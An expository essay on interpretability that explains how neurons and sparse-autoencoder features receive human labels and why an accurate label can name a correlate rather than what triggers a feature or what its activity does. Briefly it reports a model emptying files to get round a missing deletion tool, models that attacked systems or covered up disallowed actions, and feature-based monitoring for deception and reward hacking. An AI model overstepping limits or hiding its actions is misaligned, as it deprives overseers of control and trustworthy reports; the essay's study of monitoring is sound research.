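# When an accurate human-vocabulary description of a model's internal categories is not its reason

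## Internal categories in neural networks and the labels people give them

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Much of the work consists of finding *internal categories*, which are sets of inputs that a network treats alike internally, and giving each one a *label*, which is a description in ordinary words. AI companies now read labels when they check a model before release, so it matters whether a label describes what the network responds to or only something that tends to accompany it.

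Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview describes a training episode in which the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files. A bug had left the deletion tool out of the environment, so the model emptied the files instead. As it worked towards this plan, an internal unit labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The workaround solved the task, but Anthropic worried that training on it might teach the model to ignore an implied restriction, an act it "internally represents as morally wrong", and that this habit might spread to other situations.

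Suppose that the unit responds to any passage in which someone does something other than what they were told to do. Many such passages are full of guilt and shame, so the label would fit most of the text on which the unit is active. It would still be the wrong explanation for the emptied files, because the model may not have represented that act as immoral at all. This is only a supposition, but we can't rule it out from the label alone.

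### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long. These numbers are the *activations*. They change with every input, whereas the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training is over. The activations carry a great deal of information about the computation, but people cannot make sense of the raw numbers, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out.

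The smallest unit that people try to label is usually the *neuron*. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) locates neurons in the feed-forward part of a layer, which transforms each token's numbers separately (another part, attention, moves information between tokens). A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. If the output is positive, the neuron is active, or has "fired".

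A *direction* is defined by one weight for each number in an activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results measures how far the activation points in that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which every weight but one is zero. *Feature* is the common word for a neuron or direction treated as one unit of what the network represents.

Researchers study directions rather than individual neurons because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that networks represent concepts as directions, and that they represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) builds on both hypotheses. Cammarata's *Neural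 Networks Are Already Clean* disputes this account and argues that researchers misread the classic examples. On this view, most neurons in current language models have one main function, often with minor related ones, and can be studied directly.

A neural network's categories form during training, without anyone writing them in. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the model's prediction errors. Inputs that call for similar predictions tend to end up with similar activations, because later layers can then handle them with the same weights. The results can be odd. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". The growth makes sense step by step, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well label it "home improvement" and be right about most of the text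 that activates it.

Inputs can also belong to one category because they lead to the same output. One neuron in the same essay responds to the Titanic and appeared to have several other, unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" comes next. The analysis tool missed this because it used only the text before each token.

### Three ways to find a category

A *linear probe* is a classifier trained on a network's activations. The researcher collects inputs that have some property and inputs that lack it, runs the network on both, and records the activations at one layer. A fitting procedure then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. These weights define a direction, and some explanation methods get their concept vectors this way. The researcher chooses the category beforehand, and fitting the probe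 does not change the network. A probe that works on new inputs shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the network uses it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn that a useful predictor may pick out a variable on which the model does not rely.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs no property chosen in advance. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations out of a few ingredients taken from a very large stock. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder takes an activation x and computes for each feature i a strength fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds everything to a constant b:

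x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training looks for the encoder and decoder that make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. It includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. The penalty leads the autoencoder to describe each activation with a small set of features and leave the rest at zero. The largest dictionary in the paper had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the 34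 million features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

This objective does not measure whether a feature means anything to people. Training keeps a feature because it helps reconstruct activations with few features active at once, and people look for its meaning afterwards. The method is attractive mainly because they often find one.

*Clustering* sorts activations into groups. In the simplest procedure, k-means, the researcher picks a number of groups and a starting centre for each. The algorithm assigns every activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned activations, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each activation then belongs to exactly one cluster, while a sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of features active on the same token. Someone has to describe the clusters in words if the aim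 is to explain a network to people, but clusters can be useful without names. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, cluster the activations at each layer to improve a tool that reads out the concepts represented there. In practice, the clusters mainly show which activations to discard because they give poor readouts.

### How the words get attached

The oldest approach is to start from a list of human concepts and look for matches in the network. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, with a list that included reward hacking (getting the reward for a task in a way the designers did not intend), deception, distress and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of examples for these concepts, and Anthropic used the pairs to pick out the corresponding SAE features. It later added others that had stood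 out in individual transcripts. Starting from a list lets researchers search for what worries them, but, as Feldhus and Kopf observe, it may miss anything the network has learned that is not on the list. A search for the best match will also always return something, even if the network has no category that corresponds to the concept.

The second approach leaves the vocabulary open and uses a language model to summarise the inputs that activate a feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* automates the labelling because a dictionary can hold millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a language model receives ten documents on which the feature was active, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten on which it was not. The instructions tell it to infer when the feature activates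 and to consider the words before each marked token as well, since these often matter. Its answer becomes the label. Similar procedures work for neurons and for clusters.

The accuracy of a label depends largely on which documents the labelling model is given. Templeton and colleagues named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge; its weaker activations include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that such names give a false sense of security, since most of the time when this feature is active the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The label describes the strongest activations accurately but fits the rest poorly. Earlier work, which *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) takes as its starting point,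 found that automated labels can also be vague or inaccurate, and researchers have developed several ways of scoring them.

The third approach trains a language model to describe activations directly, without collecting example texts. An ordinary probe returns a number or a single token, whereas *LatentQA* trains a decoder language model on activations paired with questions and answers, so it can answer open-ended questions about an activation in free text. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs no example answers. One model, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation into text, a second model reconstructs the activation from that text alone, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction close. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in this objective makes the text readable or related in meaning to the activation. They keep the text readable by first training both models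 on ordinary summaries of passages and later adding a penalty term.

None of these procedures requires the words to name what the network computes. The matching search can select a feature that responds to tone of voice, provided that the tone differs between the two halves of the pairs. A labelling model that reads twenty documents is not shown the weights that made the feature active or the later layers that use it, and any phrase that fits the marked passages completes its task. A verbalizer succeeds if its text lets the other model recover the numbers. The words may be right in all these cases, and often probably are, but the procedures do not guarantee it, which is why Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature description as a hypothesis. They also distinguish between a description that predicts a feature's activity or effects and an explanation that identifies computations the model really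 uses, and success at the first does not imply success at the second.

### Who reads the labels

An *overseer* here is a person or body that relies on such descriptions to approve, monitor, correct or investigate a model. Some overseers are the developers of a small system. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for people who want to understand a text classifier and its mistakes. In one example, a news classifier has a feature that is active on sports statistics. The tool displays passages that activate the feature, the classifier's right and wrong answers on those passages, and how the predicted probability of each topic varies with the feature's strength. This shows that the feature and the predictions vary together. A developer will find it natural to conclude that the model files articles under a given topic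 *because* they contain sports statistics, which may be true but is not established by the display.

Auditors read labels for internal categories when they review a model before release. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which looked for unwanted behaviour, used SAE features and models trained to describe activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitoring probes meant to detect reward hacking in real time from an internal signal that accompanies it.

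Anthropic relied on labelled features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training, and its procedure had to allow for the difference between a label and a cause. The company sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the feature had been active for what it calls "uninteresting reasons". A deception feature, for example, might be active because the model was reading an article about deception or writing a story in which a character lies. The label would be accurate in both cases, but a further filter and a manual review were needed to determine whether the model was deceiving anyone.

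Investigators who work backwards from an incident need more than a label that predicts when a feature is active. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing demand at Anthropic for forensic work on misbehaving models, including models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators in such cases often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which circumstances drove its decision. They can use the label to decide where to look, but they still have to find out what made the feature active in that episode and whether its activity contributed to what the model did next.

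## How a description can be accurate and still not be the reason

A label can fit nearly every input in a category without naming what switches the category on or what its activity changes.

### Accuracy, trigger and role

A label's *accuracy* on a set of inputs D is the fraction of inputs x in D for which the label and the category agree, meaning L(x) = A(x). Here L(x) is 1 if the label fits x and 0 if it does not, and A(x) is 1 if the category is active on x and 0 if it is not.

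The score depends on the set as well as the label. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Fred Dretske's example of doorbells. As long as only visitors ring the bells in a neighbourhood, a ringing bell is a perfect sign that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them, the sign becomes unreliable, even though pressing the button still rings the bell.

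A category's *trigger* is the input property that switches it on when only that property changes. Its *role* is the effect of its activity on the network's later computation and output. To find the role, researchers keep the input fixed, remove or alter the activity, and compare what the network does with and without the change. The *reason* is the trigger and the role together. A *correlate* is another property that accompanies the trigger in the data people have examined.

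Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, make a similar distinction for research on the mechanisms inside networks. They define accuracy as how probable an explanation makes the data that researchers used to build it. They treat success on data that nobody had at the time as a separate virtue, which they call fruitfulness. They count an explanation as valid only if it traces a causal chain step by step, so a statistical correlation does not qualify. One of their examples of an accidental truth is a 1964 school board whose members all happen to be bald. "Bald" accurately describes every member, but baldness is presumably not why any of them is on the board.

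Someone who asks why a network has an active "wolf" unit may want to know what switches the unit on, what it does downstream, or why training produced it. The last question is historical, and its answer need not match how the network works now. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) notes that the circuit diagram in a clothes dryer's manual describes how the designers meant the dryer to work, and that the owner will mostly need it when the dryer stops working that way. Knowing what a thing is for can still be very useful for prediction. Millikan also notes that we can confidently predict that a smoke alarm will sound in smoke without knowing what is inside it.

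### Wolves, dogs and snow

Suppose that a network classifies photographs of animals. Of 1,000 photographs, 500 show wolves and 500 show dogs, and 95% of the wolves but only 5% of the dogs are standing on snow. One unit in the network fires exactly when there is snow in the picture. (The example is invented, so we can simply stipulate this.)

| | Snow: the unit fires | No snow: the unit is silent |
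|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 475 | 25 |
| Dogs | 25 | 475 |

Someone now labels the unit "wolf". If the label is right, the unit should fire on every wolf and no dogs. It does so for 475 wolves and 475 dogs, so the label is correct for 950 of the 1,000 photographs, and most people would accept 95% accuracy.

We can then edit 200 of the photographs, 100 of each animal, so that every wolf stands on grass and every dog on snow. The unit fires on all of these dogs and none of these wolves, so "snow" is right on all 200 photographs and "wolf" on none. Only the ground has changed, since the network and the animals are the same as before. The ground must therefore account for the change in the unit's activity, which means that snow triggers the unit and "wolf" names only a correlate.

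The original photographs did include evidence against "wolf", which was wrong for the 25 wolves without snow and the 25 dogs with it, but these exceptions are easy to miss. If a labelling model receives ten active and ten inactive examples, drawn at random from these photographs, the chance that every active example is a wolf and every inactive one a dog is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Such a sample contains no evidence that favours "snow" over "wolf", and the model may well suggest "wolf" first because the photographs are of animals.

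A labeller who does notice the exceptions could amend the label instead of replacing it. "A wolf or a dog on snow" is right on all 1,000 photographs and all 200 edited ones. To choose between labels in such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest scoring each explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus a measure of its complexity, and preferring explanations that no small change would improve. "Snow" scores higher than the amended label because it is equally accurate and simpler. Simplicity is only a guide, though. Testing the model on a photograph of an empty snowfield would settle the matter directly.

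We still don't know what the unit does. Suppose the next layer multiplies the unit's activity by a positive weight and adds the result to the score for "wolf". The unit then makes that answer more likely. If the network mistakes a husky in the snow for a wolf, the reason may be that the unit detected snow and raised the "wolf" score enough to change the answer. Here "wolf" is a reasonable label for what the unit promotes but a poor one for what it detects, and a person who reads only the label can't tell which it describes.

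If the unit's outgoing weights are set to zero, it still fires on every snowy photograph, and "snow" still scores 100%. But the later layers no longer receive anything from it, so silencing it would not change any of the network's answers. The label "snow" therefore describes what triggers the unit but cannot help explain why the network called anything a wolf.

In both versions, training produced a snow detector because snow and wolves appeared together in the training photographs, so detecting snow was an easy way to reduce errors. Wolves are therefore part of the reason the unit exists, although snow, not the wolf, switches it on.

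### Hearts and kidneys

The photographs contained 50 exceptions to the label "wolf", but a correlate can have none. In a standard example, philosophers suppose that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of exactly the same animals. The descriptions still differ in meaning, because having a heart and having a kidney are different properties.

Suppose a unit in a language model responds to animals with hearts. If every real animal with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa, the label "animals with kidneys" will fit the unit's response to every real animal, and testing more of them won't reveal that the label names the wrong property. But a language model's inputs are texts, which can separate properties that always occur together in nature. A text can describe a patient who has had both kidneys removed, or an invented animal that never had any. A researcher can change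 the kidneys in the description, leave the heart alone, and see whether the unit still fires.

Hearts also show why a category's role is not the same as its history. A beating heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses the sound as an example of a side effect rather than a function. The activity of a unit in a network may likewise change several things downstream, perhaps only some of which helped to reduce errors during training. An ablation, which removes the unit's activity, can reveal both kinds of effect without showing which ones helped.

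### The frog's fly detector

The best-known dispute about this kind of case concerns frogs. The University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition* describes how Lettvin and colleagues moved small dark shapes into a frog's field of view. Certain neurons in the retina fired when a small, convex object entered their part of the visual field, but not in response to static objects, concave contours or flickering shadows. Comparisons like these narrow down what triggers the neurons, provided that each one changes only a single property.

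A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In the wild, many of these are flies, so "fly detector" would be a fairly accurate label for the internal state that sets off the tongue. But Bergman points out that a pellet from an air gun might set off the same state just as reliably. On the definitions above, being small, dark and moving is the trigger, the flick of the tongue is the role, and being a fly is a correlate.

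Philosophers also use the frog to ask what its internal state *represents*, which determines when the frog has made a mistake. If the state represents a fly, a frog that snaps at a pellet has misperceived it, but if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, the frog saw the pellet correctly and was unlucky. According to *teleological* theories, what a state represents depends on biological functions, which usually means the effects for which natural selection favoured a system. Usher (2004) describes a common version, on which the frog's neurons represent flies even though the frog reacts to any dark moving dot.

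People most often associate this side with Millikan, but her own answer is not quite "fly". The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives it as "frog food". She argues that the frog's eye does not signal a little black speck to the tongue, because being a black speck plays no part in how a flick of the tongue helps a frog leave descendants. Something else about what the tongue catches must play that part. She does not think there is a principled way to decide whether this is the presence of a fly, nutrition or certain protein molecules, and she accepts that the content is vague to that extent.

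Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, sets out the options using toads, whose hunting neuroscientists have studied in detail. A toad normally goes after targets of the right size that are elongated and move lengthwise, as a worm does. Certain cells in its brain fire at a high rate in response to such targets. A cardboard rectangle moving lengthwise can set them off, but a stunned cricket moved sideways by an experimenter normally does not, even though it is good food. The toad misrepresents the cardboard if the firing represents food, but represents it correctly if the firing represents something worm-like.

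The essay leaves the question open, but Neander answers it in later work summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. On her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to. Natural selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestors had. A frog's visual system is not causally sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutrition. Selection could have favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things, and Neander concludes that the frog's perceptual state represents those features.

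The two philosophers agree on most of the biology. Neander accepts that selection favoured the response because small, dark, moving things were nutritious often enough. Millikan distinguishes the properties a state represents from those that cause it, so she can accept that the cause is the look of the object. A review of Neander's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces the disagreement to the part of the frog that each side examines. Millikan's side starts from the system that uses the signal, whose response is useful only if food is there, while Neander's starts from the system that produces the signal, which responds to visible features.

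The two answers fairly clearly address different questions. Neander's describes the trigger, which is what the detector responds to. Millikan's describes part of the history, the condition that made the response worth having. Neither describes the role, which is the flick of the tongue. A real disagreement remains about which facts determine when a frog is in error, but someone labeling a unit in a network can record the trigger and the history separately without settling it. The encyclopedia also raises the possibility that different descriptions of content suit different theoretical purposes.

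An answer to the historical question can mislead when someone reads it as a description of the trigger. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures, the kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. The kimu enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. "Absence of snorf" explains why kimu have the state, and Millikan is willing to say that the state represents this. But anyone who used the phrase to predict behaviour would be wrong in some cases, because the kimu would eagerly walk over to a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf.

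For some neurons, biologists can describe both the trigger and the role. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes cells in dragonflies that stay silent unless a target about one or two degrees across moves in a particular direction within the right part of the visual field. Their activity makes the dragonfly move quickly along a certain path, which lets it catch prey 95% of the time. "Prey detector" would be a natural and probably fairly accurate name for these cells. But they fire because of the target's size, direction and position, and their firing produces a movement, so the reason for what they do can be stated without the word "prey".

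A description of a role also needs a stopping point. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes increases their uptake of oxygen. This lets them live on higher ground, where the richer pasture improves their health and their chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the change for this whole series of effects. The definition of role used here stops at the network's output, so a unit's role doesn't include what people do with a classifier's answer, even though that may matter a great deal.

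### Labels that fit every possible input

A sceptic can accept all these examples and still object that each depends on an exception, such as a wolf on grass, a pellet or a patient without kidneys. The philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined that all the flies in a frog's surroundings, and nothing else there, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful to the frog as snapping at small, dark, moving things. If a label is similarly accurate for every possible input to a model, no experiment on the inputs can show that it names a mere correlate, and it is hard to see what would make it one.

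For the trigger, the objection may be correct. Suppose a unit fires on triangles with three equal sides. These are also exactly the triangles with three equal angles. A trigger is defined by what happens when one property changes alone, and neither of these can, so both labels are equally acceptable. The earlier layers may still compare only the sides. Finding that out would take experiments inside the network, such as interchange interventions, which give a component the value it had on a different input.

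However, most of the pairs of descriptions that matter in practice coincide only in the cases people have checked, unlike the sides and angles of a triangle. Dretske's example was an ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets guide it downwards, away from oxygen, which is toxic to it. In the bacterium's normal surroundings, "towards less oxygen" and "along the magnetic field" describe the same direction. An experimenter can use a bar magnet to make these directions differ, leading the bacterium upwards to its death.

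The objection fails altogether for the role, because even a label that perfectly matches when a unit fires does not determine how the unit affects the network's answers. Two networks could be identical up to and including the snow unit but differ in the unit's outgoing weight, which raises the score for "wolf" in one network and is zero in the other. The two units fire on exactly the same inputs, so any label is equally accurate for both on every possible set of inputs. Yet silencing the unit can change the first network's answers and cannot change the second's.

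A description of a whole system can also be accurate without being the reason for what the system does. Millikan discusses Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer described as constantly trying to get its queen out early, although its program contains no such instruction. The description might be true of every game the computer could play, but a programmer who wanted to stop the habit would find no line to delete. Millikan thinks it matters whether the habit follows logically from the design or is only a causal result of it. If it follows logically, she is willing to say the computer was designed to bring its queen out early, even though nobody chose that feature separately. This seems a fair point about design, but it does not help the programmer find the part that needs changing.

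Researchers have already encountered a version of this problem in neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that two teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced two explanations of the same model that both looked valid. The mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other, so at least one explanation must be wrong somewhere.

Nobody checks a label on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and a test covers perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand. If a label makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.3%, but only for inputs from the same source. Millikan warns against confusing a lack of evidence about what natural selection favoured with the lack of any fact about it, and the same applies here. If every wolf in the 1,000 photographs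 had stood on snow and every dog on bare ground, the labels "wolf" and "snow" would both have been 100% accurate. The unit would still have been a snow detector, and the label "wolf" would have failed on a photograph of a wolf without snow.

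## Automated labels for neurons and features, and what their scores measure

Usually, one language model writes a feature's label and another grades it on a few dozen short passages. The grade measures how well the label predicts the feature's activity on those passages. If the label names something that merely tends to appear with the feature's actual trigger, the grade can reveal this only if some of the passages contain one without the other.

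### From lists of visual concepts to simulated neurons

Automated labelling started with image models. Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017, relies on images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each concept on a fixed list, such as "dog", "lamp" or "striped". Let M be all the pixels where a unit is strongly active, and C all the pixels marked with some concept. The score for that unit and concept is

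IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|

This "intersection over union" is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest score. Because the method compares locations, it could distinguish a unit that responds to snow from one that responds to wolves, if "snow" is on the list. It would be less able to distinguish concepts that occupy the same pixels, such as a dog and its fur.

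*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) dropped the fixed list and used GPT-4 to write descriptions of neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. According to Bau Lab's notes on the project, *Automated Interpretability*, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and used the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly, because GPT-4 wrote better explanations from these than from random passages. GPT-4 received the passages with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short explanation. It then received the explanation with other passages, without their activations, and *simulated* the neuron by predicting its activation at each token.

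If sₜ is the simulated activity at token t and aₜ the real activity, the score is the correlation between them:

r = Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)²]

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means the prediction rises and falls exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Most explanations scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

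OpenAI acknowledged that even high-scoring explanations described when a neuron fired without describing the mechanism that made it fire. They might therefore fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, "since they are simply describing a correlation". Bills and colleagues also had a test that came closer to the model's own use of a neuron. This test, *ablation scoring*, replaces the neuron's real activity with the simulated activity and compares the model's outputs. It took a lot of compute, and they mostly relied on the correlation between simulated and real activity, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

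### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, which is slow when a dictionary holds millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues proposed scores that take less compute. Their pipeline runs a model on ten million tokens of text and records where each SAE feature is active. It then prompts Llama 3.1 70B to describe each feature from 40 passages where the feature is active. Each passage is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens highlighted and their strengths listed. A million labels made this way cost about $200.

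If the pipeline picks only the strongest activations, the label may fit the feature's other activity poorly, as "Golden Gate Bridge" did. Sampling evenly from every level of activation can instead produce a label so broad that it hardly means anything.

Paulo and colleagues score a label by using it as a yes-or-no test of whether the feature is active. Accuracy on random text would be nearly useless, because a feature is typically active in less than 0.01% of contexts and a label that matched no text would be right more than 99.99% of the time. They therefore score labels on a mixture of passages where the feature is active and passages where it is inactive.

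In *detection*, the grading model reads the label and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the grader judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. Using both helps because a label that names the right word but omits the context can do well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection, particularly if the word is common. Neither score involves changing anything inside the model. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind typically look for correlations with the input, and they offer a separate score for a feature's effect on the output.

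Detection and fuzzing remain in wide use. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied automated labelling in a research programme that began in autumn 2025, call Delphi the current standard for SAE features. Delphi is EleutherAI's software for producing labels and scoring them in this way. Many people see automated labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, where the labelling models include Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite. Some labelling prompts now contain more than the passages that activate a feature. For one feature of the model Qwen3.5-4B, Neuronpedia gave the labelling model the tokens with the strongest activations, the tokens that followed them, and the output tokens that the feature promotes. The published explanation begins "Let's analyze the provided lists", so Neuronpedia stored the labelling model's working as the answer, presumably without anyone reading it first.

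### High scores for wrong labels

A label can be too narrow, which lowers its recall, or too broad, which lowers its precision. *Recall* is the share of inputs activating the feature that the label fits. *Precision* is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has perfect recall but poor precision, because it also fits "bus stop". The label "stop after don't" has perfect precision but lower recall, because it misses every "won't stop".

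Checks on the strongest activations can measure only recall, and most existing evaluations of neuron labels rely on such checks alone, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025). Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show with a short calculation in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* why adding a few random passages doesn't fix this.

Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test of Bills and colleagues used ten passages, five with top activations and five at random. The top passages all contain "2000", so the label fits them. The mistake comes to light only if a passage contains "2001". If a fraction p of all passages do, the chance that at least one of five random passages does is

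1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that the random passages include one is about 0.5%. Unless a top passage also mentions 2001, the label will get a perfect score about 199 times in 200, even though the neuron ignores half of what the label names. A tester would need about 3,000 random passages for a 95% chance of including at least one that mentions 2001.

Starting from the label is far quicker. If a tester writes ten passages that fit the label, five for each year, the neuron will fail to activate on half of them. Huang and colleagues audited labels partly in this way and found high error rates even among those with the best simulation scores.

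For the same reason, a small random sample can easily miss the exceptions to a correlation, as with the wolves and the snow. Detection with random inactive passages also has this weakness. Most of those passages are unrelated to both the trigger and the label, so a grader can reject them using almost any description that is roughly on topic.

Human graders cost more and don't remove the problem. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) used paid raters to judge labels for image neurons and scored the labels with a correlation over a wider range of inputs, which accounts for precision as well as recall. Its supplement estimates that about $2.20 per label pays for three raters on each of 180 images, and that the resulting correlation has an expected error of around 20% to 25%.

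The less informative of two labels can also score higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne read Delphi's labels for 50 SAE features of the model Gemma-2-2B and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about the upcoming output, two were false, and three were hard to read. The researchers then asked interpretability experts to investigate features with prompts and steering. On 27 features, the experts' labels averaged 58% on detection, against 85% for Delphi's.

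One expert wrote that a feature was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59%, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Another expert described what a feature anticipated in the next token and got 55%, while Delphi's description of the input got 85.5%. The experts may have been wrong about some features, and the sample is small. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scores differ partly because labels with qualifications are harder for the grader to apply. If so, anyone who selects labels by score will tend to discard qualifications, along with statements about a feature's role.

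A high score does not show that a network has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and on copies from before any training. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B label them and computed fuzzing scores. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

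The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still produces similar activations each time it reads the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a grader can confirm the label. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks the features of later layers responded to more tokens. The gap between trained and random scores was also wider in the smallest models. But a random network predicts text very badly, and no training has given its features a use. A feature that only indicates which word the model has read can still get a good fuzzing score, which is a reason to be cautious about ambitious labels such as "reasoning".

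### One neuron, several corpora

Before any of these pipelines existed, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that one set of texts could support a confident label for a neuron while another set supported a very different one. They collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were historical statements that began with a date, and those from novels described people pulling documents or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket.

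The researchers repeated this for 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators looked at ten sentences at a time, without knowing whether these were top activations or a random selection. They agreed that 80% of the sets of top sentences had a pattern, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four corpora, however, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Randomly chosen directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did.

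Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the activations. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, and sentences close together in a region tend to resemble each other. Whichever direction one looks in, the furthest sentences in a corpus are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share a theme. The theme may come from the neighbourhood and have little to do with the direction. (The "neurons" here were the 768 numbers in BERT's final output for a sentence, not the feed-forward neurons that most later work labels, so the result need not carry over to those.)

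Changing the corpus changes many things at once, which makes it hard to say why a label failed. Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* makes a more controlled comparison using Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other without loss, so a researcher can change a sentence's script without changing its language, wording or meaning.

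Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases that native speakers checked, and ran them all through the model Gemma-3-27B. For each sentence, Karne selected the features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "political leaders", rather than spelling or language. If a feature's label is right, the feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The *miss rate* is the percentage of cases in which it is inactive.

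| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
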